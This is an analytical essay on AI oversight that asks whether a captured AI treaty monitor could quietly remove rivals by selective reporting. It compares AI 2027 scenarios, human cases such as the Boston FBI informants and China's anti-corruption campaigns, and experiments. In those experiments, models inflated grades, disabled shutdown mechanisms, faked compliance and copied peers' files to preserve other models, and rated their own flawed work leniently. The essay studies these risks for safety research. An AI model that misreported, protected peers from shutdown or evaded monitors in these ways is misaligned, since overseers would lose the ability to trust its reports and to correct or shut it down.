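Enforcement could also be most effective against the rivals that people would most want to keep, because an AI trained to defer to people would probably accept an order to shut down, even a mistaken one. Agent-4, by contrast, has copied itself to data centres around the world by the time China has fully shut it down, and more than a dozen governments later choose to run it.

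### An enforcer with no rivals

Each of the two endings of *AI 2027* has its own version of Consensus-1, a single AI that enforces an international agreement. Like the night-watchman AI described earlier, Consensus-1 is in a position to prevent any competitor from emerging.

| | 2026 scenario | *AI 2027*, race ending | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIs that design it | Elara-3 (aligned), Agent-4 and Deep-2 (misaligned) | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 (both misaligned) | Safer-4 (aligned) and DeepCent-2 (misaligned) |
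| Public purpose | Enforce an AI arms control treaty | Help America, China and everyone else to flourish | Enforce a peace treaty |
| Hidden purpose | Enforce a division of space among the three AIs | Serve the goals of the two AIs | Enforce a division of space between the two AIs |
| People who know | The highest levels of the US government | Nobody | The White House |
| Result | Humans survive but lose three-quarters of space | Almost everyone dies in 2030 | Humans survive under a US-led world government |

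In the race ending, international inspectors watch America and China replace the chips that run their old models. They can truthfully certify that every replacement chip runs Consensus-1, but they can't learn its goals this way. In the 2026 scenario, countries at first enforce the treaty by shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cutting the fast cables between the remaining chips. Inspectors can check both by looking. Over the following year, enforcement passes to Consensus-1, which runs on most of the world's AI chips, and most governments don't know its real instructions.

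Consensus-1 shows where step 5 of the argument could lead, to an enforcer that nobody can check, although it isn't described as reporting some violators and hiding others. People do much better in the two versions that an aligned AI helped to design. In the 2026 scenario, Elara-3 was able to help only because the mutual evaluation had come out in its favour. Another inference is that, with the opposite verdict, two misaligned AIs might have designed Consensus-1 by themselves, and the result could have resembled the race ending.

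Scenarios can illustrate how events might fit together, but they don't prove that those events are likely, because their writers choose what happens next. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, commented that the 2026 scenario was a bit too fast and too optimistic. He thought the United States might have kept racing, or a world war might have broken out. He took the story seriously partly because similar things happen quite often in the role-playing exercises his team runs.

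That Consensus-1 reappears in the later scenario is also weak evidence, since its author took the idea from *AI 2027* after trying two other endings and running into problems with both. He also says he chose a future in which the deal holds largely because it was easier to model.

### Obedient rivals and hesitant overseers

A monitor can't accurately report a violation by a rival that follows the rules. If the chance of a violation in the six-developer example is 5% a year instead of 30%, an average of about 3.2 of the four rivals are still open after five years, and the chance that all four are gone is about 0.2%.

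Developers would probably become more careful once they saw that a single report could get a company shut down. Birch and Cedar would have the same reason to be careful, because they may not know the monitor is protecting them. If all six developers complied, the treaty would be working, and the monitor's bias would make little difference.

The takeover argument therefore works only if some violations happen despite the threat of closure. Ambiguous rules or accidents could cause them. A company may also be unable to control its own models, as when Neuro-2 removed the safety check without telling NeuroMorph's engineers. A monitor that advised on new rules might recommend ones its rivals would struggle to follow. But accurate reports couldn't hurt a developer with a clean record. To remove that developer, the monitor would have to fabricate a violation, which inspectors are much better placed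 to catch.

Overseers might also receive a damning report and do nothing. One reader of the 2026 scenario predicted that evidence of Agent-4's misalignment would make headlines for only a day, and guessed that AI would have to kill about 10,000 people by accident before attitudes changed, citing two polls in which AI ranked as the least important issue. In *AI 2027*, the committee that oversees OpenBrain sees the evidence against Agent-4 and votes 6–4 to keep using it in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, a difference of two members' votes.

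If the overseers in the example closed a developer after half the reports, about 1.9 rivals would remain after five years. If they acted on one report in ten, about 3.5 would remain, and the monitor would have achieved very little. Fines would harm rivals less than closures, though they could still slow a small research group more than a large company.

A treaty body with clear instructions to shut down violators would depend less on public attention than an elected government would. Overseers might also come to rely on AI so heavily that they rarely questioned its advice. *Could a company overpower nations* suggests how: if drones could hunt down anyone in the world, for example, people might need AI-run surveillance and drone police to keep murder under control, and armies might need AI to defend against other countries' AI. Overseers could then feel that rejecting the monitor's recommendations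 was more dangerous than following them.

### Easier ways to gain power

A monitor capable of planning all this might have better options, such as breaking into a rival's computers instead of waiting for the rival to make a mistake. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that if early artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level ability across most fields) wants to stop competing projects, it will use conventional methods like this.

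Sabotage is risky, because people who discover it may shut the saboteur down. Agent-5, the successor to Agent-4 in Kokotajlo and colleagues' race ending, is patient for a similar reason. It could plausibly launch a coup in late 2027, but people could probably still shut it down. It therefore works within the existing political system and mostly follows the rules, doing something nefarious only when it is extremely sure that nobody will catch it.

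This supports the idea that a misaligned AI might prefer lawful methods, but not that it would choose selective enforcement. Agent-5 gains power mostly by being useful. It advises officials and manages factories, and people give it more and more authority. Selective enforcement seems better suited to a less capable AI with a narrower job, since the AI only has to recognise its allies and leave them out of its reports.

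Safeguards against illegal behaviour might also fail to prevent this method. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes designing AI systems to comply with the substance and procedure of the law, partly so that people can't use them to subvert democratic institutions unlawfully. A monitor that complied would have to report Birch if the law required it to report everything it found. But training might teach it to avoid only the offences that its trainers can detect. The victim of a break-in is likely to complain, but nobody who benefits from an omission will, so a monitor could learn to obey other laws while still leaving violations out of its reports.

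A more serious difficulty is that the method is slow. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that a model that knows it will be replaced within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance of success. A five-year campaign of accurate reports wouldn't help such a model unless its successors continued it. Agent-4 avoids this problem by designing Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests, but a monitor wouldn't normally design its own replacement. The plan could survive if one company trained every version and each inherited the same bias, and then no single version would need to have the whole plan.

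### Would people be safer without the monitor?

Some of the monitor's work would be beneficial even if the monitor was captured. If Alder is training a misaligned model, shutting Alder down removes a real danger. Whether people end up safer depends partly on what happens to Alder's resources. Suppose Alder and Birch are both training misaligned models, and either model would need most of the world's chips to take over. Closing Alder leaves one dangerous model instead of two. But if Alder's chips go to Birch, Birch's model may become more powerful than either model could have become while they were competing.

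Without a monitor, the six developers would commit an average of nine violations in five years (6 × 0.3 × 5), all uncaught. By this measure, the captured monitor is much better than none, because it reduces the number of uncaught violations to about 3.4. Three of those are by Birch and Cedar, and the rest are violations by rivals that the monitor failed to detect.

The count leaves out two harms of the captured monitor. Without a monitor, there would still be six developers, so more people and AI systems could resist a takeover by one of them. Overseers would also know that they lacked information, whereas with the captured monitor they would be wrongly reassured by the lack of reports about Birch.

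When overseers decide whether to use a monitor, they won't know whether it is captured. Let *a* be the risk of a takeover without a monitor, *b* the risk with an honest one and *c* the risk with a captured one. If a captured monitor is worse than none, using the monitor reduces the overall risk only when

chance of capture < (*a* − *b*) / (*c* − *b*).

With invented risks of 10%, 4% and 25%, the limit is 6/21, or about 29%. If *c* is lower than *a*, the monitor is worth having even if it is certain to be captured. Supporters and critics of AI monitoring could therefore agree about how selective enforcement works and still disagree about whether to accept the risk.

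Having no monitoring may not be a lasting option. Scher and Thiergart imagine a future in which a superhuman AI helps solve the main technical problems of alignment, then runs a global system to prevent the development of misaligned AI. They think some kind of international regime against dangerous AI work seems inevitable if humanity builds powerful AI and avoids catastrophe. But that regime could rely more on human inspectors and less on an AI's judgement, so a possibly captured monitor isn't the only alternative to having none.

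In *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis*, Karnofsky considers a company that releases a system with a real chance of causing a global catastrophe because others would otherwise release something even more dangerous. He regards this as a last resort and wants a high bar for it, because the people deciding may be biased towards thinking the world is better off if they act first. A government whose own companies had built the monitor could easily have the same bias when estimating the chance of capture.

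## Has selective enforcement removed rivals in human institutions?

Officials have certainly protected some criminals while prosecuting their rivals, in one case for decades. It is harder to show that the bias brought the rivals down, since most were guilty and might have been prosecuted anyway. The best-documented cases are the FBI's use of gangsters as informants in Boston, the conviction of the Mexican security chief Genaro García Luna, and China's campaigns against corruption.

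### Boston's protected informants

In the mid-1960s the FBI made fighting the Mafia its highest national priority. In 1965 FBI agent Paul Rico recruited Stephen Flemmi, a Boston gangster and reputed murderer with close contacts in the Mafia's Patriarca family. James "Whitey" Bulger became an informant in 1975, and a year later the FBI helped make the two men partners. Federal judge Mark Wolf found in *United States v. Salemme* (1999) that they shared a dislike of the Mafia, a desire to profit criminally from its destruction, and the FBI's promise to protect them.

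Flemmi and Bulger gave the FBI good information. Flemmi helped it imprison three generations of the Patriarca family's leaders. In 1980 he and Bulger risked their lives by visiting the Mafia's Boston headquarters to find out how agents could bug it. Flemmi worried that the microphones would also pick up evidence of his and Bulger's own crimes. Their handler, John Connolly, and Connolly's supervisor, John Morris, assured them that the tapes wouldn't be a problem. The agents were offering to use the recordings against the Mafia and ignore any evidence against their informants.

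Some of the FBI's silence was routine. It didn't use an informant's own statements to investigate him, and it wouldn't share them with anyone else who was investigating him. It often refused even to tell prosecutors who its informants were. William Weld, a former chief federal prosecutor in Boston, testified that he would have expected to be told to "go pound sand" if he had asked. These rules were sensible, because an informant whose name leaks may be killed. But they made it very difficult for anyone outside the FBI to notice that Connolly was shielding Bulger and Flemmi. Connolly resembles the supervisor in Tirole's model, who sides with the worker he is supposed to inspect.

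Other agencies could also investigate the two men, so silence alone couldn't protect them. In 1969 Rico warned Flemmi that an indictment was coming, and Flemmi fled. In 1979 the prosecutor Jeremiah O'Sullivan left Bulger and Flemmi out of an indictment over fixed horse races. He later told Congress that they had been minor players. According to the House Committee on Government Reform's *Everything Secret Degenerates* (2004), committee members showed him his own memorandum, which gave the pair a substantial role in every part of the scheme, and he replied, "You got me." Connolly and Morris had asked him not to indict the pair, according to the blog mattofboston, but O'Sullivan said he left them out for lack of corroborating evidence.

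Bulger and Flemmi allegedly murdered at least 19 people while they were informants. The House committee also found that federal officials protecting informants had frustrated or compromised major investigations in seven states.

Some of the accusations in Boston were false. Flemmi helped Rico recruit another gangster, Joseph Barboza, as a witness. Barboza told agents that he wouldn't say anything that would let his friend Jimmy Flemmi, Stephen's brother, "fry." At a murder trial in 1968, he left Jimmy Flemmi out of his account and testified falsely against others. The jury convicted six men. The committee had evidence that four of them were innocent, and two of those four died in prison. Everyone knew that there had been a murder, so Barboza needed somebody else to blame. If only the monitor has detected an undeclared training run, it can leave the run out of its account without blaming anyone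 else.

The arrangement began to break down in January 1995, when prosecutors charged Bulger and Flemmi with extortion and racketeering. Connolly, by then retired, had learned of the coming indictment from former colleagues and warned Bulger, who disappeared. Wolf wrote in *United States v. Flemmi* (D. Mass. 2001) that until the day before the indictment, the FBI had refused to tell the chief federal prosecutor whether either man was an informant. Flemmi, who was still in Boston when the police came, argued that the FBI had promised him immunity. The hearings on that claim made the two men's relationship with the FBI public. In 2000, a higher court reversed part of Wolf's 1999 ruling.

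The FBI's internal investigation did much worse. In 1997 its Office of Professional Responsibility reported no evidence that prosecutors had treated either man leniently. The House committee called this finding "untrue", citing O'Sullivan's testimony and Justice Department documents. The committee obtained the documents only after challenging the President's claim that he could withhold them.

According to the *American Journalism Review*, Wolf found that an FBI agent had earlier told the *Boston Globe* that Bulger was an informant. The agent had accepted gifts and money from Bulger and Flemmi, feared that they would reveal it, and calculated that the story would lead the Mafia to murder Bulger. His report was itself selective, since he told the truth about Bulger to get rid of him while concealing the gifts and money he had taken.

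The informants' bias probably did not bring down the Mafia's leaders. The FBI was already determined to imprison them, so Flemmi and Bulger didn't have to mislead anyone about who deserved attention. Their bias mattered more for their own fate, because they stayed free while their competitors went to prison. Informants outside Boston also targeted rivals. Retired agents told the Herald-Standard that informants commonly inform to eliminate rivals or settle grudges. Most of the people whom Scarpa, another murderous informant, reported were his gangland enemies. The agents knew their informants were holding things back and used them anyway.

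### What the García Luna trial proved

García Luna ran Mexico's Federal Investigative Agency from 2001 to 2005, then controlled the federal police as Secretary of Public Security until 2012. On 21 February 2023, a jury in New York convicted him of drug crimes and of making false statements. Peltz and Calvan (2023) reported that he was the highest-ranking current or former Mexican official to stand trial in the United States. He received 460 months in prison and a $2 million fine for helping the Sinaloa drug cartel for a decade in return for millions of dollars in bribes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ex-Mexican Secretary of Public Security Genaro Garcia Luna Sentenced*.

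If the authorities' account is right, he had nearly everything a captured monitor would want. According to the U.S. Secret Service's announcement of the verdict (2023), it was "proven at trial" that he let the cartel's cocaine pass safely, gave the cartel information about investigations into its activities, and helped it attack rival cartels. JURIST's *Mexico ex-official convicted of bribery in US over cartel ties* (2023) adds that federal police served as the cartel's bodyguards and that its members could wear police uniforms and badges.

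The authorities use the phrase "as proven at trial" to cover more than the jury had to decide. ASIS International's *Mexican Ex-Security Leader Convicted of Taking Bribes from Drug Cartel* (2023) lists the five counts: taking part in a continuing criminal enterprise, three conspiracies to distribute or import cocaine, and false statements. None of them is for acting against rival cartels, and the jury could have convicted him on all five without agreeing that he had ever helped attack one.

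The claim about rivals depends on testimony. WHYY's *Mexico's former public security head is convicted in the U.S* summarises witnesses who said that García Luna colluded with traffickers in raids on their rivals, and that police under him warned traffickers of coming raids. Many of the important witnesses were criminals. Mexico News Daily's *US jury convicts Mexico's ex-security minister García Luna* reported that one was Jesús Zambada, whose brother led the cartel. Such people are well placed to know about bribes, but they may also want to hurt enemies or protect friends. García Luna denied the allegations.

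It is well established that Mexico's top police official worked for one cartel, and fairly credible that he turned the police against its competitors. Nobody at the trial had to measure how much those competitors lost as a result. All the large cartels were legitimate targets, so a raid on a rival would have looked like good police work whatever its motive. To estimate the effect of the bribes, one would have to compare arrests across cartels, allowing for each cartel's size and how easy its members were to catch.

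A court in another country convicted García Luna more than ten years after he left office. According to The Intercept's *Trial of Mexico's Former Top Cop Neglected U.S. Role* (2023), the trial left what American officials had known about him mostly unexplored.

### Who falls in China's anti-corruption campaigns?

Researchers can study China statistically because it has so many cases. There were almost 2.7 million investigations of officials at all levels between November 2012, when Xi Jinping became leader of the Communist Party, and October 2017, according to China Leadership Monitor. The party's discipline commissions investigate suspected officials first, then decide whether to hand their cases to prosecutors.

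Before Xi's campaign, local leaders had great freedom to choose targets. *Weapons of the Powerful* (Zhu and Zhang, 2016) explains that a province's party secretary, its most powerful official, could largely decide whether to pursue corruption or tolerate it. Corruption was so common, and its definition so broad, that investigators could find guilty officials almost anywhere. On average, five to eight years passed between an official's first corrupt act and its discovery.

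Zhu and Zhang asked whether new secretaries used this freedom against their predecessors' followers. They counted the officials of county rank or higher whom prosecutors investigated each year in all 31 provinces from 1996 to 2012, an average of 83 per province. They classed a secretary as belonging to a strong faction if he shared a birthplace, school or workplace with a current or retired member of the party's top committee, or if his parents were senior revolutionaries or officials. They then compared each province with itself over time, adjusting for factors such as its income and number of officials.

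| Outgoing secretary | Incoming secretary | Estimated change in officials investigated per year | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong faction | Rival strong faction | +16 | Yes |
| Strong faction | Same faction | −15 | Yes |
| Strong faction | Weak or no faction | About 0 | No |
| Weak or no faction | Strong faction | About 0 | No |
| Weak or no faction | Weak or no faction | −4 | No |

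Each row compares one kind of handover with all the others. Across the main models, investigations rose by 13 to 17 a year, or 15–20%, when a secretary from one strong faction replaced one from another strong faction. The decline when both secretaries came from the same faction is less certain, because it was not statistically significant without the adjustments.

Two further results support the idea that the secretaries were attacking rival networks. The increase disappeared when the new secretary had already worked in the province and presumably had supporters there. It also took time to appear, becoming large in about the third year. Zhu and Zhang suggest that a new secretary needs time to gain control of the investigators and collect evidence.

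However, Zhu and Zhang know only how many officials each province investigated, not whose followers they were. A new secretary with no obligations to local officials might be freer to pursue corruption of every kind. That wouldn't easily explain why a secretary from a strong faction had no such effect after a weak predecessor, but the totals alone can't rule it out.

*Personal Ties, Meritocracy, and China's Anti-Corruption Campaign* (Lorentzen and Lu, 2018) covers the first three years of Xi's campaign. It tracks the 322 people who served on the provinces' top party committees in 2012, just before he took power. By late 2015 the party had investigated 27 of them, but none of the 41 who shared a home province, school or workplace with Xi. At the overall rate, one would expect it to have investigated three or four of those 41.

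Lorentzen and Lu calculate a 3.4% probability of a difference this large if ties to Xi had no effect. But if the party had investigated just one of the 41, a shortfall at least that large would arise by chance about 11% of the time. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the officials' careers. In a separate analysis of people without ties to Xi, experience in the central government was associated with a much lower risk of investigation, so some of the apparent protection for Xi's associates might have come from their jobs.

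Ties to the other six members of the top committee, who included the head of the commission running the campaign, gave no clear protection. However, the estimate is imprecise and covers the six as a group.

Lorentzen and Lu found much less evidence that Xi was removing his rivals. They mapped the reported connections among more than 1,000 fallen officials. The largest network centred on three senior figures who were not direct competitors for Xi's job. Bo Xilai, whom many had considered Xi's most serious potential challenger, had also fallen, but relatively few of his associates fell with him, and he ranked only 49th in importance in that network.

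There was also evidence that the campaign punished real corruption. In a 2012 survey of 2,700 private firms in 23 cities, firms tended to report worse problems with corruption and the courts in cities where the party later investigated more officials. City leaders who had won promotion despite weak economic growth and without the usual experience were also more likely to face investigation. This evidence is the main reply to the claim that the campaign was a purge. Convictions would be poor evidence of real corruption, because Lorentzen and Lu found no announced investigation that ended in dropped charges or exoneration.

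Even if those investigated were guilty, that doesn't explain why none of Xi's associates were investigated. One possible explanation is that he had always chosen unusually honest colleagues. Lorentzen and Lu think this conflicts with reporting on his family's wealth, though they cite another study that gives it some support.

The two papers seem to disagree about whether corruption or rivalry determines who is investigated, but both could be right. Zhu and Zhang found no connection between investigations and two rough measures of corruption, government spending and the share of state-owned firms in the economy. However, they were explaining why a province investigates more officials in some years than in others, whereas Lorentzen and Lu's survey evidence compares cities. Corrupt places could have had more investigations overall while factional conflict influenced when they happened. Zhu and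 Zhang also warn that their explanation may not apply under Xi, who gave the central commission far more power.

Enforcers may select targets by policy area rather than by faction. Oxford Law Blogs (2023) describes research on whether anti-corruption agencies divide their attention this way. A scholar interviewed in the Current Digest of the Chinese Press (2026) argues that uneven enforcement can be a deliberate strategy of government rather than a sign of incapacity. If investigators concentrate on one industry for a year, many of its officials will lose their posts regardless of their patrons. A leader could still choose that industry because his rivals work there, much as an AI monitor could propose a neutral-sounding limit that spares an ally.

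### What the cases have in common

Apart from Barboza's, the accusations were mostly true, which helped the people making them. Connolly could point to convictions of Mafia leaders, and the Chinese Communist Party can point to officials with unexplained fortunes. Someone who complains of bias in such a case appears to be defending criminals.

Omission was central in Boston and, if Lorentzen and Lu are right, in China. But in Boston and Mexico, officials also had to warn their allies, because others were investigating too. These warnings made the officials vulnerable. Connolly was tried for helping Bulger escape and convicted of obstructing justice. He might have been much harder to convict if he had only failed to write things down. A monitor that is the overseers' only source of evidence wouldn't need to warn anyone.

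The agencies responsible did little to expose this. A court and Congress uncovered most of the Boston story, American prosecutors brought the case against García Luna, and academics found the patterns in China. But these outsiders usually needed information from inside. Flemmi implicated Connolly as part of a plea agreement, and former cartel leaders testified against García Luna. Lorentzen and Lu relied on the party's own announcements.

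### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Connolly had to rely on friendships. Many of his colleagues helped to protect Bulger and Flemmi, but not all of them did, and the relationship grew over years of shared dinners and gifts. Copies of an AI monitor could all have the same bias from the start, without having to recruit one another. But overseers who discovered the bias in one copy would have good reason to suspect the rest, much more than they would have to suspect other human agents after catching a corrupt one.

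Copies of a monitor with the same aims might also have no reason to defect, because they may not have separate interests as human accomplices do. Flemmi could hope to gain by testifying against Connolly, and the agent who spoke to the *Globe* was trying to save himself. If the developer that the monitor protects doesn't know about the protection, there is no human accomplice to testify either.

An AI monitor could act much faster than the new party secretaries in Zhu and Zhang's data, who took about three years to produce a large increase in investigations, partly because they first had to gain control of the investigators. A monitor would already control its own analysis and could examine every developer's records on its first day. Courts and inspectors would still take time to act on its reports, so the overseers might have months or years to notice a pattern even if the monitor chose its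 targets within hours.

Better records are the strongest reason to expect AI monitors to be easier to catch than human ones. FBI rules required agents to document every contact with an informant, but Wolf found only one report on what the agents and informants had discussed at their dinners, and no record of the gifts. A developer can save everything an AI monitor reads and writes, and can run the monitor again on the same evidence, which nobody could do with Connolly.

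Records are useful only if independent people can see them. The FBI's files contained enough to discredit Barboza's testimony, and the lead prosecutor said that if he had seen them, he would never have indicted the defendants. A company might refuse to release its monitor's logs because they contained trade secrets, and a government might refuse for security reasons.

The Boston and García Luna cases are known only because somebody exposed them, so they can't show how common selective enforcement is. If one in ten such arrangements becomes public, two known cases imply about twenty in total, but if nine in ten do, there may be no others. The known cases may also be unusually clumsy, since large bribes and murders attract attention that a few missing reports would not. They also show cause and effect less clearly than an experiment like the one in Gujarat, India, in which researchers changed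 who assigned and paid pollution auditors.

The Chinese studies avoid part of this problem because they began with every province, or every member of the top provincial committees, rather than with known scandals. They could therefore have found that factional ties made no difference. Lorentzen and Lu found no clear effect for ties to the six leaders other than Xi.

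## Do today's AI systems go easier on some parties than on others?

In experiments, AI systems often treat some parties more leniently than others, though how much depends on the model and on how researchers present the case. The cause is easier to isolate than in the human cases because a researcher can give a model the same evidence hundreds of times and change only whose conduct it describes or what the verdict will lead to.

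The systems in these experiments are language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding agents, and most of them act as graders or reviewers.

### Grading a colleague that faces shutdown

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) studies peer-preservation, in which a model acts against its instructions to keep another model, its peer, from being shut down. In the scenario, a company has one AI agent grade another and shuts down any agent whose grade is too low. The researchers put eight models in the grader's position, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. They never asked the grader to protect its peer, and only let it learn how the peer had behaved when the two worked together before.

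Two of their six scenarios test whether the grader inflates scores. In one, the grader summarises a year of the peer's financial results and assigns a grade from A to C. The accounts show steady losses, so the company's guidelines require a C, which means the peer is shut down. In the other, the grader marks 20 of the peer's answers against a benchmark. The company retires the peer if its score falls below a threshold, and the researchers picked answers that fall below it.

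The history between the two agents is good, neutral or bad, with trust scores of 9.5, 5.2 and 2.1 out of 10. Depending on the version, the grader finds this history in a company file, reads it in both a file and its instructions, or retrieves it from a summary of its own memories. The peer deserves to fail in every version, so an honest grader would fail it regardless of the history.

All eight models protected their peers in some way, including peers they recognised as uncooperative, though they protected cooperative peers more. Besides misreporting results, models disabled shutdown mechanisms, pretended to comply when they expected to be watched, and copied a peer's files to another server. One of the most dramatic figures concerns shutdown rather than grading. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reported that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown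 mechanism to protect a well-liked peer 99.7% of the time.

Critics of earlier shutdown experiments had argued that the prompts provoked the behaviour. According to Fortune, a Google DeepMind team found that models hardly ever schemed to preserve themselves when the prompt didn't stress how important their goal was, and that businesses almost never write prompts that do. Dawn Song, one of the peer-preservation researchers, replied that her team's prompts contained no such language. Her reply answers this objection well, but a model may still infer that the relationship ought to matter from a file that rates a colleague's trustworthiness to one decimal place, and a monitor inspecting Birch's data centre would be unlikely to find such a file.

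A 2026 replication tested five of the eight models, and in most scenarios the relationship affected evaluations in the same direction as in the original study. All five models favoured the peer whatever the history, and more so when the history was good. The size of the effect was less consistent. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original values, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team then repeated its own Gemini test with the same set-up and also got different numbers, so Google may have altered the model. If so, overseers could be relying on a different model from the one they tested a few months earlier.

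The replication's main text says it ran 50 trials for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. One of its tables instead lists 50 for the original experiment and 100 for the replication, which may be a mix-up. With 50 trials, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That sample is large enough to detect a large difference between good and bad peers but too small to rank the models. The replication also covered only the behaviours for which the original had reported statistically significant results, and another language model scored the transcripts for misreporting.

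The most informative test in the replication replaces the AI peer with a human employee whom the company will fire over a low score. Across four models, the graders protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. This makes loyalty among AI systems a less likely explanation. The models may instead be reluctant to make anyone lose their place, especially somebody who has treated them well. A monitor with that disposition would tend to spare Alder as well as Birch, and would favour Birch only to the extent that it had a better history with Birch.

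The replicators had a model classify the written reasoning of Kimi K2.5. In 99% of the misbehaving runs, Kimi K2.5 had noticed the conflict with its instructions and justified its choice anyway, so the graders weren't just careless. More reasoning reduced peer-preservation in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 but increased it in Gemini 3 Flash. Larger Qwen3.5 models showed less peer-preservation, but the decline was uneven, and one model family is weak evidence for a trend.

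Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 sometimes refused to do the grading on the grounds that shutting down the peer was unethical. A refusal is inconvenient for the company but much better than an inflated grade, because the company can see the refusal and find another grader.

A smaller experiment also found large differences between models. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* tested how GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 responded to decisions to shut down a peer, or to shut down the model itself with and without a peer present. Some models strategically overrode the decision, some refused on principle and some complied fully. When a peer was present, GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation rose from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. So a monitor that shows almost no problems when tested alone could behave very differently alongside other systems.

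### Reviewing their own work

A monitor may have to judge its own actions, for instance when a coding agent reviews code it wrote. Researchers have suspected for several years that this makes models lenient. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that GPT-4's answers won 10% more often when GPT-4 judged them than when people did, and Claude-v1's won 25% more often when Claude-v1 was the judge. The paper treated this as inconclusive because the data were limited and the differences small.

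Comparisons like this also have trouble separating favouritism from taste, because a model presumably writes the kind of answer it considers good and so may prefer its own answers on their merits. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, avoided the problem by having models rate the same action in different parts of a conversation. In the baseline, the action appeared in the user's message, submitted for review. In the other formats, it appeared in one of the model's own earlier messages, or the model produced and rated it in a single reply. They report testing ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, though their list has eleven.

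In one test, the model wrote a patch (a small change to a program) for real software problems and rated how likely the patch was to be correct. The researchers ran the software's own tests to check whether it worked.

The ratings were measured with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and a reviewer who guesses scores 0.5.

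In the baseline format, AUROC was 0.99, meaning the reviewer ranked about 1 pair in 100 wrongly. It fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared in the model's earlier turn, and to 0.89, or about 11 wrong pairs in 100, when the model wrote and rated the patch in one reply. These figures come from one comparison involving GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 and aren't an average over all the models. AUROC stayed at 0.99 when Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same two formats, so the formats alone didn't cause the drop.

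The decline came mostly from higher ratings for broken patches, so a reviewer with this bias is most lenient about the work that most needs to be stopped. Ratings for working patches rose less because they were already high.

Security reviews showed the same bias. The researchers planted comments in program files that led models to write insecure code, then asked the models whether to approve it. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve the code when it was presented as their own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline format, but at 0 when the leak was presented as its own action. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer made no consistent difference.

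Telling a model that it had written a patch had little effect on its ratings. Average ratings usually differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale, whoever the model was told had written the patch. The bias appeared when the action was in the model's own part of the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had just produced the action itself. Khullar and colleagues point out that developers can avoid most of the bias by moving the action into a fresh conversation.

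This result is mildly reassuring about monitors that inspect copies of themselves. A copy's records would reach the monitor as material for review, much like the baseline, and knowing that a copy produced them might not matter. But the code's author had nothing at stake in the experiment. Peer-preservation appeared when a low score meant shutdown, and these tests can't rule out that a monitor would be more protective of a copy facing shutdown. The tests were also short, and real agents may work through many more steps.

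Khullar and colleagues conclude that models with no apparent plan can produce failures that resemble collusion. Overseers therefore can't exclude such failures by ruling out scheming, nor can they conclude that a monitor has been captured just because it excuses its own actions.

### Relatives, rivals and arbitrary groups

A treaty body's monitor would mostly judge other companies' systems, so favouritism towards related models matters more than favouritism towards itself. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites earlier work showing that AI judges can systematically prefer outputs from models in their own family or from "student" models that learned from them.

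A judge's leniency toward a related model is hard to interpret, because related models often have similar training and may make the same mistakes. If a judge wrongly classifies a line of code as safe, it will approve that line when a related model writes it, without favouring anyone. The effect could still be serious. If the monitor and Birch's model came from the same developer, the monitor might miss Birch's violations more often than Alder's, although the enforcement would be selective only in its result.

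The design of *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) could help to separate the explanations. Nine judges mark answers by 39 models to difficult exam questions in 14 subjects without seeing an answer key, and the paper measures how similar each judge is to each model it marks. Since the questions have known answers, a researcher can see when a judge accepts a wrong one.

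Swapping the developers' names on those wrong answers, as suggested earlier for monitors, would test whether a judge is loyal to its own developer. A loyal judge should accept more of the answers when they carry its developer's name, while a judge that only makes the same mistakes should accept the same answers under either name.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) varied the names in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, but they measured whom a model believes rather than whom it excuses. They gave 12 open-weight models (trained models that their developers publish for anyone to run) questions from nine sets. Each question had one correct answer. Before answering, the model saw that seven other participants had all given the same wrong answer. The researchers counted how often the model switched to that answer from the one it gave when alone.

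In some versions, the participants belonged to the model's own group or to another group. The groups were AIs and humans, two model families, or simply "Blue" and "Green".

| How the groups differ | No groups mentioned | Own group gives the wrong answer | Other group gives the wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue or Green | 13.3% | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 13.3% | 17.4% | 11.8% (not significant) |
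| Model family | 13.3% | 16.4% (not significant) | 6.9% |
| Average | 13.3% | 16.7% | 7.6% |

On average, models followed members of their own group about 3.5 percentage points more often than they followed unlabelled participants, and members of another group about 5.6 points less often. The drop for other groups was largest for Blue and Green, where group membership meant nothing. This looks more like a habit that models could have learned from human writing than a judgment about who would make a useful ally. The effects were much larger in a classic experiment on people that Soffer and colleagues cite, where conformity rose from 32% to 58% for the subject's own group and fell to 8% for the other.

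The comparison between model families is the closest to a comparison between developers. Ten of the 12 models followed their own family more often, but the average increase was not statistically significant. It became significant without Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that gave in to the majority far more than the others did. The other family was always GPT, so the result could reflect something negative the models had learned about GPT in particular rather than a general distrust of competitors.

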